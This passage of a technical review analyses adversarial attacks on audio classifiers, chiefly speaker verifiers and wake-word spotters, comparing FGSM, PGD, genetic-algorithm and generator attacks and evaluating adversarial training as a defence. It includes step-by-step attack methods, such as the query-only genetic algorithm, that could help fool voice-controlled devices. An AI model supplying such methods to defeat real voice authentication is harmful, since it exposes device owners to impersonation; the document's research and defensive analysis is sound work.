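
FRR ≈ 2 × (1 − accuracy) − FAR

| Test | Accuracy | FAR | Implied FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, Mel features | 85.50% → 37.50% | 1.46% → 69.76% | 28% → 55% |
| YOHO, MFCCs | 87.50% → 25.75% | 4.88% → 94.63% | 20% → 54% |
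| NTIMIT, Mel features | 84.26% → 24.40% | 10.98% → 79.19% | 21% → 72% |
| NTIMIT, MFCCs | 82.14% → 10.20% | 1.73% → 82.08% | 34% → 98% |
| Rebuilt sound, other features | 81% → 62.25% | 16% → 46% | 22% → 30% |
| Rebuilt sound, other features and speech data | 81.55% → 58.93% | 12% → 46% | 25% → 36% |

The first four rows are white-box attacks that fed altered features straight into the network, so they measure the network's weakness, not whether a sound could cause the same errors. One step made the verifier wrong far more often than right. The MFCC networks lost the most accuracy, but an ε of 0.2 is not an equivalent change for MFCCs and Mel bands, so the difference does not show that MFCCs are more fragile.

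For the fifth row, Kreuk and colleagues calculated the step on the network that takes Mel features as input and rebuilt a waveform from the altered features. They then computed MFCCs from that waveform and gave them to the other network, so the attack had to work after both the conversion back to sound and the change of network. Their frames were 64 milliseconds long and started every 4 milliseconds. They chose this unusually short interval because it improves the quality of the rebuilt sound.

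With frames that close together, one second of sound gives about 15,275 feature values from only 8,000 samples, so rebuilding the audio must lose some of the changes FGSM made. Accuracy fell by 19 points with the rebuilt audio, compared with 48 when the altered Mel features went directly into the Mel-feature network. The smaller drop is consistent with such a loss, though the change of network could also explain it.

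The MFCC network wrongly accepted 4.88 percent of impostors from the original features, 16 percent from control recordings rebuilt without any attack, and 46 percent from attacked recordings. If both tests used the same trained network, as seems likely, the rebuilding caused about 11 points of the rise and the perturbation caused 30. The paper would have overstated the effect of FGSM by more than a third if it had compared the attacked recordings with the original features instead of the controls.

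In the last row, the attacker's network was trained on NTIMIT with Mel features, and the target on YOHO with MFCCs. The result was much the same. A single step computed on a substitute network raised the false accept rate from 12 to 46 percent on a verifier whose parameters, features and training data the attacker had not used.

False accepts rose more than false rejects in every row. If the scores are roughly normal, the white-box step on YOHO's Mel features moved impostor scores by about 2.7 standard deviations and genuine scores by only 0.7. In the fifth row, the shifts were 0.9 and 0.2. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on transcription suggested that false rejects would be easier to cause. The difference may come from the task, since an impostor only has to sound like somebody else, while a false accept by a wake-word detector requires other words, or music, to resemble the keyword. The high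 FAR in this experiment therefore can't be used to predict the FAR of wake-word detectors.

The verifier was also weak. Kreuk and colleagues took its design from a Google system for verifying speakers of "OK Google", and they attribute its modest starting accuracy to having only about 15.6 hours of speech in YOHO, compared with 333 hours for the Google system. The rates also rest on few trials. All four FAR figures for YOHO correspond to whole numbers out of 205, which would make the starting rate of 1.46 percent three false accepts. The starting rates are therefore imprecise, although the rises are far too large to be due to chance. Unlike a wake-word detector, the verifier scored each recording once, so the attack did not have to work across overlapping windows.

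To check whether people could hear the change, Kreuk and colleagues ran an ABX test with 50 pairs of recordings and eight listeners for each pair. The listeners were right 54 percent of the time. With about 400 judgements, the 95 percent interval is roughly 49 to 59 percent, so they may have heard a slight difference or none. But both recordings in each pair were rebuilt from Mel features, and the resulting artefacts may have masked the perturbation. The change might have been easier to hear if listeners had compared the attacked version with the speaker's natural voice.

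## Experiments on spoken-command benchmarks: one step against many

In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (June 2026), Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani attacked a classifier that correctly recognises 98.37 percent of unmodified recordings from *Speech Commands*, a public collection of one-second, one-word clips. One step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) caused it to misclassify 8.88 percent of recordings, and ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) caused it to misclassify 45.65 percent. In earlier experiments on the same collection, error rates under FGSM ranged from 36 to 88 percent.

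### What an error on a one-second clip means

The classifier in the 2026 experiment chose among 35 words, and the test set had 4,273 clips. Other researchers keep ten command words, such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go", and group the rest in an "unknown" class. Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices*, count about 105,000 clips in the collection, with roughly 3,750 for each of the ten commands. Accuracy is a fair summary when the classes are this balanced, but measuring false accepts per hour, or testing whether an attack works across overlapping windows, requires a continuous audio stream.

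An error on the 35-word task counts as both kinds of mistake. If a clip of "up" comes out as "down", a detector for "up" has missed its keyword and a detector for "down" has fired on the wrong word. With N equally common words and an error rate E, the averages over all the words are

FRR = E

FAR per clip = E / (N − 1)

The conversion to FRR and FAR treats the classifier as 35 detectors, one per word, each of which fires when its word has the highest posterior, with no separate threshold. Under FGSM, the average word has an FRR of 8.88 percent and a FAR of 0.26 percent per clip. Under PGD, the FRR is 45.65 percent and the FAR is 1.34 percent. The FAR is lower because each word has 34 times as many clips that could cause a false accept as clips that could be falsely rejected.

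Targeted attacks are a better guide to false accepts, since an attacker usually wants one particular word. When Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani chose a target word, FGSM made the classifier output it on 3.63 percent of clips and PGD on 12.63 percent. For false rejects, the untargeted figures are more useful, at least for a detector with one keyword, because it does not trigger whichever wrong word the classifier picks.

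### One step and ten steps on a transformer

The classifier is an Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a network that cuts a spectrogram into patches and combines them using attention. FGSM and PGD had the same limit, ε = 0.01. The paper describes such attacks as working on the waveform, so ε is probably in units of sample amplitude. In those units, a perturbation of 0.01 added to speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05 gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 14 decibels and is plainly audible as a hiss.

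The success rate seems to include clips that the classifier got wrong without any attack, because success and accuracy add up to 100 percent. If so, FGSM added 7.25 percentage points, or about 310 clips, to an ordinary error rate of 1.63 percent. Random noise of the same size might have caused some of those added errors, but the paper gives no result for it.

The PGD figure probably understates what many steps can do, because each of the ten steps had a size of 0.01, the whole of the permitted change. If the attack starts from the original recording, its first step is FGSM and moves almost every sample up or down by 0.01. The next step either moves a sample back to its original value or pushes it against the limit, which holds it in place. The change to a sample can therefore only be −0.01, 0 or 0.01. If the best change for a sample is 0.004, this attack can't reach it, but two steps of 0.002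 would.

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani ran the same attacks on three other tasks, using convolutional networks for environmental sounds and urban scenes, and a speaker verifier.

| Task | Accuracy without attack | FGSM success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 98.37% | 8.88% | 45.65% |
| Environmental sounds | 86.22% | 44.86% | 50.06% |
| Urban scenes | 76.65% | 84.04% | 92.21% |
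| Speaker verification | 99.66% | 9.32% | 99.60% |

The gap between one step and ten ranges from 5 percentage points to 90. On urban scenes, a single step was nearly as effective as ten, perhaps because the clips last ten seconds and give the step ten times as many samples to change. The network also misclassified almost a quarter of these clips before any attack. On speaker verification, testing with FGSM alone would have made the model look robust, but ten steps broke it almost completely.

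### Higher error rates in earlier experiments

The keyword spotter in Hwang's 2023 undergraduate thesis at the University of Illinois lost 29.1 points of accuracy under FGSM and 62 under PGD, both at an SNR of 45 decibels. In 2020, Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues attacked three small convolutional networks, the smallest of which takes up 1.8 megabytes. One network takes raw audio as input and the other two take log-Mel features. The researchers perturbed the waveform with ε from 0.001 to 0.1 and gave exact error rates for 0.1.

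The table converts the waveform limits into SNR, again for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05. It also includes Pintor and colleagues' four-word spotter, whose accuracy fell from 99 percent to zero.

| Experiment | SNR | Error under FGSM | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | 45 dB | 35.6% | 79.0% (45 steps) |
| Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani | 14 dB | 8.88% | 45.65% (10 steps) |
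| Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues | −6 dB | 79.8–88.0% | 100% (20 steps) |
| Pintor and colleagues | Limit on the spectrogram | Not tested | 100% (200 steps) |

An SNR of −6 decibels means that the perturbation has twice the amplitude of the speech. A classifier that receives only noise and guesses randomly among ten words is wrong 90 percent of the time, so loudness alone could explain FGSM's error rates of 80 to 88 percent. It can't explain the 100 percent under PGD, because random guesses would sometimes be correct. To be wrong on every clip, the network must still be responding to the calculated pattern.

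Loudness may also explain why FGSM perturbations computed on one of the three networks caused error rates of 67 to 82 percent on another. Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks transfer, but if loud noise causes most of the errors, it hardly matters which network's gradient produced the noise. PGD transferred better than FGSM in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, PGD perturbations computed on the smallest network caused an error rate of only 64.6 percent on the raw-audio network, compared with 82.2 percent for FGSM. Many steps can tune a perturbation so closely to one network that it works less well on another.

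They also delayed the perturbation by up to half a second relative to the speech, and PGD kept more of its effect than FGSM did.

### Why the error rates disagree

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) notes that a larger ε makes an attack both more effective and easier to hear. Budget differences therefore explain the high 2020 error rates, but not why FGSM did less harm to the transformer than to Hwang's spotter, because the attack on the transformer had a budget about 35 times as large in amplitude.

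The transformer may really be harder to fool. It is also possible that the ε of 0.01 applied to rescaled log-Mel features, where it would be only a small fraction of a standard deviation. A third possibility is saturation, which can leave FGSM without a usable gradient when the classifier is very confident. According to the paper, the usual loss can produce vanishing gradients, and its own attack adds a second loss based on the logits during training.

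The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimising a loss on the logits, succeeded on 77.60 percent of the transformer's clips. This is consistent with the saturation explanation but does not prove it, because the attack also had 50 iterations and the paper lists no limit of 0.01 for it. Counting the clips on which FGSM's gradient was exactly zero would show whether the explanation is correct.

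The limit on a perturbation also depends on what the attacker changes. Pintor and colleagues limited the squared changes to a spectrogram, and that limit doesn't convert into an ε on the waveform. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* uses two kinds of limit, ε for its untargeted attacks and a minimum SNR for its targeted ones.

Engineers often store a keyword spotter's numbers in fewer bits to fit it on a small device. Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues found that at ε = 0.001, 16-bit versions of their networks behaved like the full-precision ones, while 8-bit and 4-bit versions made more errors under attack.

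The most informative comparison is between one step and many on the same network with the same budget. In every *Speech Commands* experiment that included this comparison, PGD caused more errors than the single step, and usually far more.

### Why surviving FGSM does not prove robustness

A model can resist FGSM because no small change to the input would fool it, or because such a change exists but the gradient doesn't point to it. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. The computed gradient may be zero, random or misleading.

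Pintor and colleagues devised checks for several kinds of masking and for badly run attacks. Warning signs include a zero gradient on any test input and a loss that jumps by 10 percent or more, on average, under tiny random changes to the input. A third check removes the limit on the perturbation. Unlimited changes can turn a clip into any other word, so if the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. They also found that PGD in four popular software libraries returned the last input it generated, even when an earlier one had already succeeded.

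Their check for an unfinished attack tests whether the loss is still improving over the last ten steps. An attack with only ten steps, like the one on the transformer, fails this check if the loss improved at all. Even with more steps, PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) deals with this by running PGD from several random starting points and keeping the result with the highest loss.

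The defence that Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues proposed shows how much the choice of attack matters. They compress each layer by factorising its weights:

W ≈ U · diag(s) · V

During training, they add random noise to the values in s and include adversarial examples. At run time, the detector averages the posteriors of several randomly altered copies of the network; about three copies are enough. This worked better against FGSM than the three existing defences they compared it with, but its protection against 20-step PGD weakened as ε grew.

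They attribute the resistance partly to the randomness, which "makes gradient estimation difficult". This is weak protection, because an attacker can average the gradient over many random copies and follow the average. They also plot the loss around individual clips and show that it becomes much flatter after their training. But each plot covers only two of the 16,000 directions in which a one-second clip can vary, and gradient masking would also make the loss look flat in the gradient's direction.

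### Overfitting to the single step

Wang, Sun and colleagues retrained their wake-word detector on attacked queries, a method called adversarial training. López-Espejo and colleagues describe it as a way of smoothing the network's response, which can also reduce errors on ordinary speech. If all the attacked clips come from FGSM, however, the network is trained only on the original clip and the point one full step away, so it isn't trained to answer correctly between the two or in other directions.

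Suppose a keyword's logit is 3 on the original clip and −1 after a full FGSM step, with the threshold at 0. Training could raise the logit along the whole path, or it could produce a network whose logit is 3 at both ends but −1 halfway. The second network withstands the full FGSM step but isn't robust. FGSM tests only the far end, where the keyword is still detected, while PGD with quarter-size steps reaches the dip after two steps.

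The gradient can also change during training. If it comes to point in a harmless direction, every new FGSM example is easy to classify, and the training loss falls while the model remains vulnerable to other perturbations. This kind of overfitting can be recognised by high accuracy under FGSM and very low accuracy under PGD.

Hwang's retrained network does not show the wide accuracy gap between single-step and multi-step attacks that overfitting to the single step should leave. Training on FGSM clips at 40 decibels raised accuracy from 64.4 to 86.4 percent under FGSM at 45 decibels, and from 21.0 to 85.0 percent under 45-step PGD at the same level. The gap between the two attacks fell from 43.4 points to 1.4.

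Hwang trained the network on perturbations with 1.8 times the amplitude of those in the test, so real robustness to the smaller test perturbations is plausible. But at the test amplitude, 45 PGD steps did far more damage to the original network than one step, so that network's loss must have been strongly curved even at that small distance. For the robustness to be real, retraining would have had to remove nearly all the curvature that PGD had exploited.

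A less interesting explanation is that the PGD clips were made using the original network's gradients. If so, the 85.0 percent result shows only that the retrained network has different weak spots, which a new attack on it might find. The abstract does not state which network's gradients PGD used or how accurate the retrained network is on ordinary clips. It also highlights the result for 40 decibels, which may be the best of several training levels.

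Hwang's figures are therefore evidence against simple overfitting only if PGD used the retrained network's own gradients. Even then, gradient masking could have weakened both attacks. It would be much more informative to run PGD on the retrained network with more steps and random starts, then raise the perturbation budget until accuracy fell to zero. An attack that needs no gradient would be a useful further check.

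A defence can also look strong because it was tested against attackers who did not expect it. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks an adversarial clip a second time to restore its correct label. The test used 1,000 clips from ten *Speech Commands* classes that the network had recognised correctly until they were attacked. The second attack restored 97.9 percent of the FGSM clips and at least 99.6 percent of those from four iterative attacks. The first attacks were standard ones, and an attacker who expected the repair might push clips further past the boundary between words. The repair could also cause the network to misclassify a clip that nobody had attacked.

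### Attacks without the victim's gradient

To avoid computing gradients through cepstral features, *Did you hear that?* attacked a *Speech Commands* classifier with a genetic algorithm. The attacker needs only the posteriors that the model returns for each query, and proceeds as follows:

1. Make a population of copies of the clip, each with random noise in some of its samples.
2. Query the model with every copy and record the posterior of the target word.
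3. Choose pairs of copies at random, favouring those with high posteriors.
4. Mix the samples of each pair into a new copy and occasionally add a little more noise.
5. Repeat until the model reports the target word, or give up after 500 rounds.

Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to turn every clip into each of the other nine words. They succeeded in 87 percent of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds per clip on a graphics processor. Untargeted attacks always succeeded. The noise affected only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample changed by more than about 0.8 percent of full scale.

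That is close to the perturbation limit at which targeted FGSM fooled the transformer on 3.63 percent of clips. The comparison favors the genetic algorithm because it attacked an older convolutional network with 90 percent accuracy. The experiment also left out the "unknown" and "silence" classes, so it did not test whether the attack could make a ten-word keyword spotter ignore a command or respond to unrelated speech.

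Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They heard the original word in 89 percent of clips, the target word in 0.6 percent, and some other word in 9.4 percent. Without results for the untouched clips, it is unclear how many of these other labels were due to the noise.

Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues used queries to estimate the gradient instead. Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds small random perturbations u to a clip and observes how the loss J responds. In its usual paired form, the estimate is

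g ≈ Σ_i [J(x + σ·u_i) − J(x − σ·u_i)] · u_i / (2nσ)

With n = 64 pairs, each estimate takes 128 queries, so 20 steps take 2,560 per clip. Both this attack and the genetic algorithm need the model's posteriors, but a device that only wakes or stays silent doesn't expose them.

Attacks that don't use gradients can also be weak. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* dropped a black-box attack called LS after it succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time. Withstanding only an attack this weak is no better evidence that a defence works than withstanding only FGSM.

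### A trained generator in place of the step

An attacker who expects to perturb many clips can train a second network to produce the perturbations. *Efficient Generation of Speech Adversarial Examples with Generative Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for keyword spotters with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator takes a clip and a target word and outputs a perturbation. A discriminator learns to tell perturbed clips from genuine ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to detect. The keyword spotter's error is also passed back through its fixed parameters to train the generator. The attacker therefore needs white-box access only during training.

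In *Fast speech adversarial example generation for keyword spotting system with conditional GAN*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained the generator against several keyword spotters at once so that it would not depend on the weaknesses of any single one. They call the success rate quite high, but the abstract gives no figure. In *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2021) report that their generator, FAPG, was up to 214 times as fast as earlier audio attacks.

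The 2026 experiments include FAPG and a conditional GAN as baselines. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani's own attack uses a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the sound from it. Their generator changes these numbers, and the codec turns the result back into a waveform. All six attacks in the table were against the transformer.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Seconds per clip |
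|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.88% | 3.63% | 0.951 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.65% | 12.63% | 2.488 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 50 steps | 77.60% | 66.22% | 13.273 |
| FAPG | 82.08% | 80.77% | 0.0153 |
| Conditional GAN | 93.72% | 93.56% | 0.0158 |
| Codec generator | 96.58% | 77.65% | 0.0067 |

Among the attacks that compute gradients for every clip, the slower ones succeeded more often. The generators avoid this trade-off because most of their computation happens during training, which the times in the table exclude. Counting training time, FGSM may still be the quickest attack for a single clip, but a generator has the advantage when there are thousands.

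The timings are rough. If each gradient step took equally long, the FGSM and PGD times would imply 0.17 seconds per step and 0.78 seconds of fixed overhead, which would be most of FGSM's time.

The success rates are also weak evidence of which attack is most effective for a given amount of noise. FGSM and PGD had to keep their changes to the waveform within 0.01, while the codec attack bounds the change in the compressed numbers but not in the waveform. The paper reports no SNR or listening test for the codec attack. It also has no control in which the codec compresses and rebuilds a clip without any attack, although this alone might cause some errors.

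In the experiments by Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, the generator takes a complete one-second recording as its input, although they present its speed of 7 milliseconds per clip as fast enough to attack live audio. An attacker who records a whole spoken command has to wait until the user finishes saying it, and by then a wake-word detector that scores the audio several times a second may already have fired.

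## Retraining experiments: do perturbed queries reduce ordinary errors?

Adversarial training may reduce a detector's errors on ordinary speech as well as under attack. In 2019, Wang, Sun and colleagues reported 45.6 percent fewer misses on unattacked recordings. The gains from plain retraining were smaller in a larger 2024 experiment, where the baseline detector had already been trained on noisy speech.

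### The training objective and two explanations

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss J. Adversarial training adds the loss on a perturbed copy x', which keeps the label y of the original query:

minimise the average of J(θ, x, y) + J(θ, x', y)

One reason this might reduce ordinary errors is that the copies lie near the decision boundary, where most training sets have few examples. In the linear detector from the earlier sections, a keyword with a logit of 3 has a loss of 0.05 and hardly affects training. An FGSM step of 0.1 lowers the logit to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31, so the copy changes the weights about 15 times as much as the original does.

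The other explanation is the smoothing effect that López-Espejo and colleagues describe. For a small FGSM step,

J(θ, x', y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ε · (|g_1| + … + |g_n|)

where the g_i are again the slopes of the loss. The objective is therefore roughly twice the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep slopes. A detector with gentler slopes should also react less to an echo or a hum that shifts the features slightly.

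If the benefit comes from boundary examples, examples made without gradients should help too. *GraphemeAug* (Zhang, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) inserted, deleted and substituted letters in a keyword and synthesised speech from the results. Training on these near-misses improved the area under the curve, a summary of performance across all thresholds, by 61 percent on a test set of synthetic near-misses, without changing performance on the keyword itself or on background sound. A direct penalty on abrupt changes in the output should help if the benefit comes from smoothness, even without new labelled examples. Experiments with such a penalty have also succeeded, so both explanations remain possible.

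### FGSM copies in speech recognition

Sun and colleagues tried adversarial training on speech recognisers in 2018, a year before the wake-word experiment. Their network reads 11 frames of features at a time and assigns a speech sound to each frame. They updated the network on each small batch of training data, computed FGSM copies of the batch from the network's current gradients, and updated the network again on the copies.

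The experiments used Aurora-4, a collection of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. Both versions of the recogniser were trained on clean and noisy speech from two microphones. The table gives word error rates for log-Mel features and an ε of 0.3, the value that worked best on separate development data.

| Test speech | Without FGSM copies | With FGSM copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.21% | 3.51% |
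| Noisy | 6.08% | 5.84% |
| Clean, with channel distortion | 6.41% | 5.79% |
| Noisy, with channel distortion | 18.11% | 14.75% |
| All | 11.05% | 9.49% |

The average error rate fell by 14 percent, and about nine tenths of that improvement came from the hardest condition. On clean speech, errors rose by 9 percent, but the clean test has only 330 sentences, so the rise may be due to chance.

Gains were smaller on CHiME-4, a set of tablet recordings made on buses and streets, in cafés and in pedestrian areas. With an ε of 0.1, the error rate fell from 30.55 to 28.82 percent on real recordings and from 26.57 to 25.16 percent on simulated ones. Among the real recordings, the rate fell by three percentage points on buses, where the recogniser made the most errors, and by less than half a point on streets, where it made the fewest.

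Since the copies double the number of training updates, the extra training alone might have caused the improvement. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the gradient's signs with random ones. They ran this control with teacher/student training, in which a network trained on clean speech provides target posteriors for one that receives noisy versions of the same sentences. Teacher/student training alone gave an average error rate of 9.70 percent on Aurora-4. Adding random perturbations lowered it to 9.48 percent, while adding FGSM perturbations instead lowered it to 8.50 percent. About four fifths of the gain from FGSM therefore depended on the direction of the step.

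This is good evidence that FGSM copies are more useful than random ones, but only for transcription, which has no accept threshold. A recogniser can also use neighbouring words to correct a misheard sound, whereas a wake-word detector has only the phrase itself.

### Penalising changes in the output

Virtual adversarial training looks for the small perturbation that changes the network's output most, whether or not the output was correct, and penalises that change. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure the change with a divergence D between the posteriors before and after the perturbation r. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

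D = Σ_k p_k(x) · ln [p_k(x) / p_k(x + r)]

The training objective is

ordinary loss + α · average of D, using the r within the limit that makes D largest

where α sets the weight of the penalty. If a perturbation lowers a keyword's posterior from 0.9 to 0.6, D is 0.23. If it lowers it only to 0.85, D is 0.01.

FGSM's way of finding a direction fails here. D has its minimum, zero, at r = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. The trainer instead works as follows:

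1. Choose a random direction and move the input a tiny distance along it.
2. Compute the gradient of D at that point. It gives a direction in which the output is more sensitive.
3. Move the original input a distance ε in the new direction.
4. Compute D for this perturbation and add it to the loss.

Miyato and colleagues limit the sum of the squared changes rather than each change separately. They report that their method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

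The penalty needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled recordings. *Sound event detection using weakly-labeled semi-supervised data* (2018) does this with log-Mel spectrograms. However, the penalty does not correct mistakes by itself. If a detector gives a spoken keyword a posterior of 0.3, the penalty encourages it to keep giving 0.3 to similar sounds, and only the ordinary loss on labelled recordings pushes the posterior up.

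Wang, Sun and Xie applied the method to a small convolutional keyword spotter and tested it on distant speech recorded with a circular microphone array. With the method, the network missed 31.9 percent fewer keywords than after ordinary training and 10.3 percent fewer than after training on adversarial examples.

These two figures imply that training on adversarial examples alone prevented 24 percent of the misses, three quarters of the reduction from virtual adversarial training. For example, if ordinary training missed 10 percent of keywords, virtual adversarial training would miss 6.8 percent and training on adversarial examples 7.6 percent. The 24 percent reduction is roughly half what the same group had reported earlier that year for a different network and different recordings.

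The evidence that the penalty works better than the examples is weaker than the evidence that either works better than ordinary training. If the miss counts were independent, the detector trained on the examples would have to miss nearly 700 keywords before a 10.3 percent difference stood out from chance. At a miss rate of 5 percent, that would take about 14,000 keyword recordings, though fewer might be enough if both detectors were tested on the same ones. The abstract gives neither the number of recordings nor the false-alarm rate.

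*Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to recognisers that transcribe whole sentences with a single network. Errors on a large collection of Mandarin speech fell by 7.0 to 12.2 percent.

### Separate statistics for perturbed queries

Adding perturbed copies can also make a network worse, and one suspected cause is batch normalisation. This common kind of layer rescales each internal value h of the network:

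h' = γ · (h − μ) / σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the current training batch, and the network learns γ and β. Suppose a value has a mean of 0 for ordinary queries and 2 for perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. Half of that variance comes from the perturbation rather than the content of the queries.

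In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) gave ordinary and perturbed images separate normalisation layers and let them share the rest of the network. After training, they discarded the layers for perturbed images. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was right on 76.7 percent of test images after ordinary training. Plain adversarial training lowered that by 3.2 points, while adversarial training with separate normalisation raised it by 0.4. The two kinds of images also seemed to differ more inside small networks. In another family of networks, switching to the normalisation layers for perturbed images lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.4 points in the smallest network and 1.9 in the largest.

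Wang, Wan and colleagues, of the University of Texas at Dallas and Meta, applied this idea to keyword spotting in 2024. Their network has about 250,000 parameters and detects "take a picture", "volume up", "volume down" and "play music". They trained it on 130,000 keyword recordings and 100,000 others, all with American accents, and tested it on 32,000 keyword recordings and 10,000 others with accents absent from the training data. They also added noise to the test recordings, using different types of noise than in training.

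The researchers trained the comparison detector on clean recordings, noisy recordings, and recordings with parts of the spectrogram masked (SpecAugment). For the adversarial versions, they also perturbed the log-Mel features of all three kinds with eight-step PGD. Their full method keeps six sets of normalisation statistics, one for each kind of recording and one for each kind's perturbed copies. The finished detector uses only the set for clean recordings. The table gives each detector's false reject rate (FRR) at the threshold where it accepts 1 percent of non-keyword clips.

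| Training | FRR, noise at 20 dB | FRR, noise at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings only | 9.03% | 13.59% |
| With added noise | 7.33% | 12.55% |
| With added noise and SpecAugment | 6.28% | 11.98% |
| The same, plus perturbed copies | 6.20% | 10.04% |
| Perturbed copies normalised separately | 5.77% | 8.59% |
| Full method, six sets of statistics | 4.98% | 7.15% |

In the louder noise, at 10 decibels, the full method missed 40 percent fewer keywords than the best detector without perturbed copies, and at 20 decibels it missed 21 percent fewer. Adding the copies alone reduced misses by 16 percent at 10 decibels and about 1 percent at 20. The reduction at 20 decibels is about 26 misses out of 2,000, which could easily be chance.

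At 20 decibels, the FRR fell by 1.30 percentage points, but only 0.08 of that came from adding perturbed copies that the network normalised together with everything else. The rest came after Wang, Wan and colleagues separated the normalisation statistics. It is unclear how much of the final drop, from 5.77 to 4.98 percent, is due to adversarial examples, because that step also separates clean recordings from noisy and masked ones. Testing a detector with three sets of statistics and no perturbed copies would answer this, but the experiment did not include one.

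The choice of statistics for the finished detector is also puzzling. Wang, Wan and colleagues kept the clean set of statistics because they expected test recordings to resemble clean speech more than artificially altered speech, but they had added noise to the test recordings. The method still worked well, so their explanation may be incomplete.

Variation between training runs is another uncertainty, because the paper gives only one result per method. Inserting a simple attention module, which adds no parameters, changed the FRR at 10 decibels by only 0.18 points when the network had one separate set for perturbed copies. With six sets, it raised the FRR from 7.15 to 8.47 percent. The module and the six sets may interact badly, but the increase could also be variation between runs, and it is nearly as large as the gain from each stage of the method.

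On *Speech Commands*, plain adversarial training raised accuracy from 97.32 to 97.64 percent, and the version with six sets raised it to 97.81 percent. The test set, a tenth of the collection, has about 6,500 clips, so these gains amount to roughly 20 and 30 fewer errors. The abstract's best figure, 98.06 percent, comes from combining adversarial training with the attention module.

### Mixing perturbation sizes

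Wang, Wan and colleagues found that perturbing each recording at several strengths between 0.1 and 0.4 worked worse than using one strength, although they had expected it to work better and each strength had its own normalisation statistics. The FRR was 7.47 percent at 20 decibels, compared with 6.28 percent for the detector trained without perturbed copies, and 10.48 percent at 10 decibels.

Wang, Wan and colleagues suggest that one strength is often enough and that several may confuse the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that image networks trained with a fixed ε resisted only attacks of that size, and it recommends drawing ε at random for each example. That recommendation is about surviving attacks, whereas Wang, Wan and colleagues counted errors on speech that nobody had attacked. A detector trained at several strengths may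 have to use some of its limited capacity to resist large perturbations that never occur in ordinary use.

The share of unperturbed training examples also fell, from half with one perturbed copy per recording to a fifth with four. Kurakin and colleagues perturbed half of each batch but gave those examples a weight of 0.3, so unperturbed images still had 77 percent of the total weight. Perturbing each recording once, at a random strength, would show whether the variety of strengths or the number of copies made the results worse.

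Small networks may also do better with weaker perturbations. In one series of networks that Xie, Tan and colleagues tested, the smallest reached 77.6 percent accuracy when trained on perturbations made in a single small step, but 77.1 percent with five steps and a limit four times as large. That network has 5.3 million parameters, about 20 times as many as the keyword spotter. FGSM copies might therefore be as useful as eight-step copies for training a wake-word detector, and they would take much less computation to make, but Wang, Wan and colleagues did not test single steps.

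### Label leaking

Training on FGSM copies carries a risk that Kurakin and colleagues call label leaking. An image network they trained on such copies classified 76.6 percent of ordinary images correctly and 86 to 89 percent of FGSM images, even though an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. Their explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of the step, and the network learns to recognise the resulting pattern.

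A two-class detector seems especially vulnerable to this because FGSM moves keyword and non-keyword queries in opposite directions. When the signs of the gradient are similar across queries, the network can learn that one pattern means "keyword" and its opposite means "not the keyword". It can then classify the perturbed copies correctly without learning anything useful about speech.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend stepping towards a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, because neither choice uses the correct label. With two classes and an accurate detector, however, the lowest-probability class is nearly always the incorrect one, so the step is the same as in FGSM and reveals just as much about the correct label. Choosing a random class avoids this problem. So does virtual adversarial training, because the perturbations r and −r change the output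 by about the same amount and the random starting direction determines which one is used.

The cause of label leaking is not fully settled. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use the correct labels. According to its analysis, training on single-step examples can change the shape of the loss function so that a step in the FGSM direction lowers the loss, and any network trained this way may show the effect.

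Label leaking cannot inflate a result on ordinary speech, since those recordings contain no perturbation to recognise, but it can waste training. In one comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images was 76.8 percent without adversarial training, 76.4 percent after adversarial training with steps towards a random class, and 74.9 percent after adversarial training with FGSM. They found no leaking with iterative attacks, so it probably does not explain the results of Wang, Wan and colleagues, who used eight steps. In a wake-word detector, a lower FRR on FGSM queries than on the original queries is a sign of leaking.

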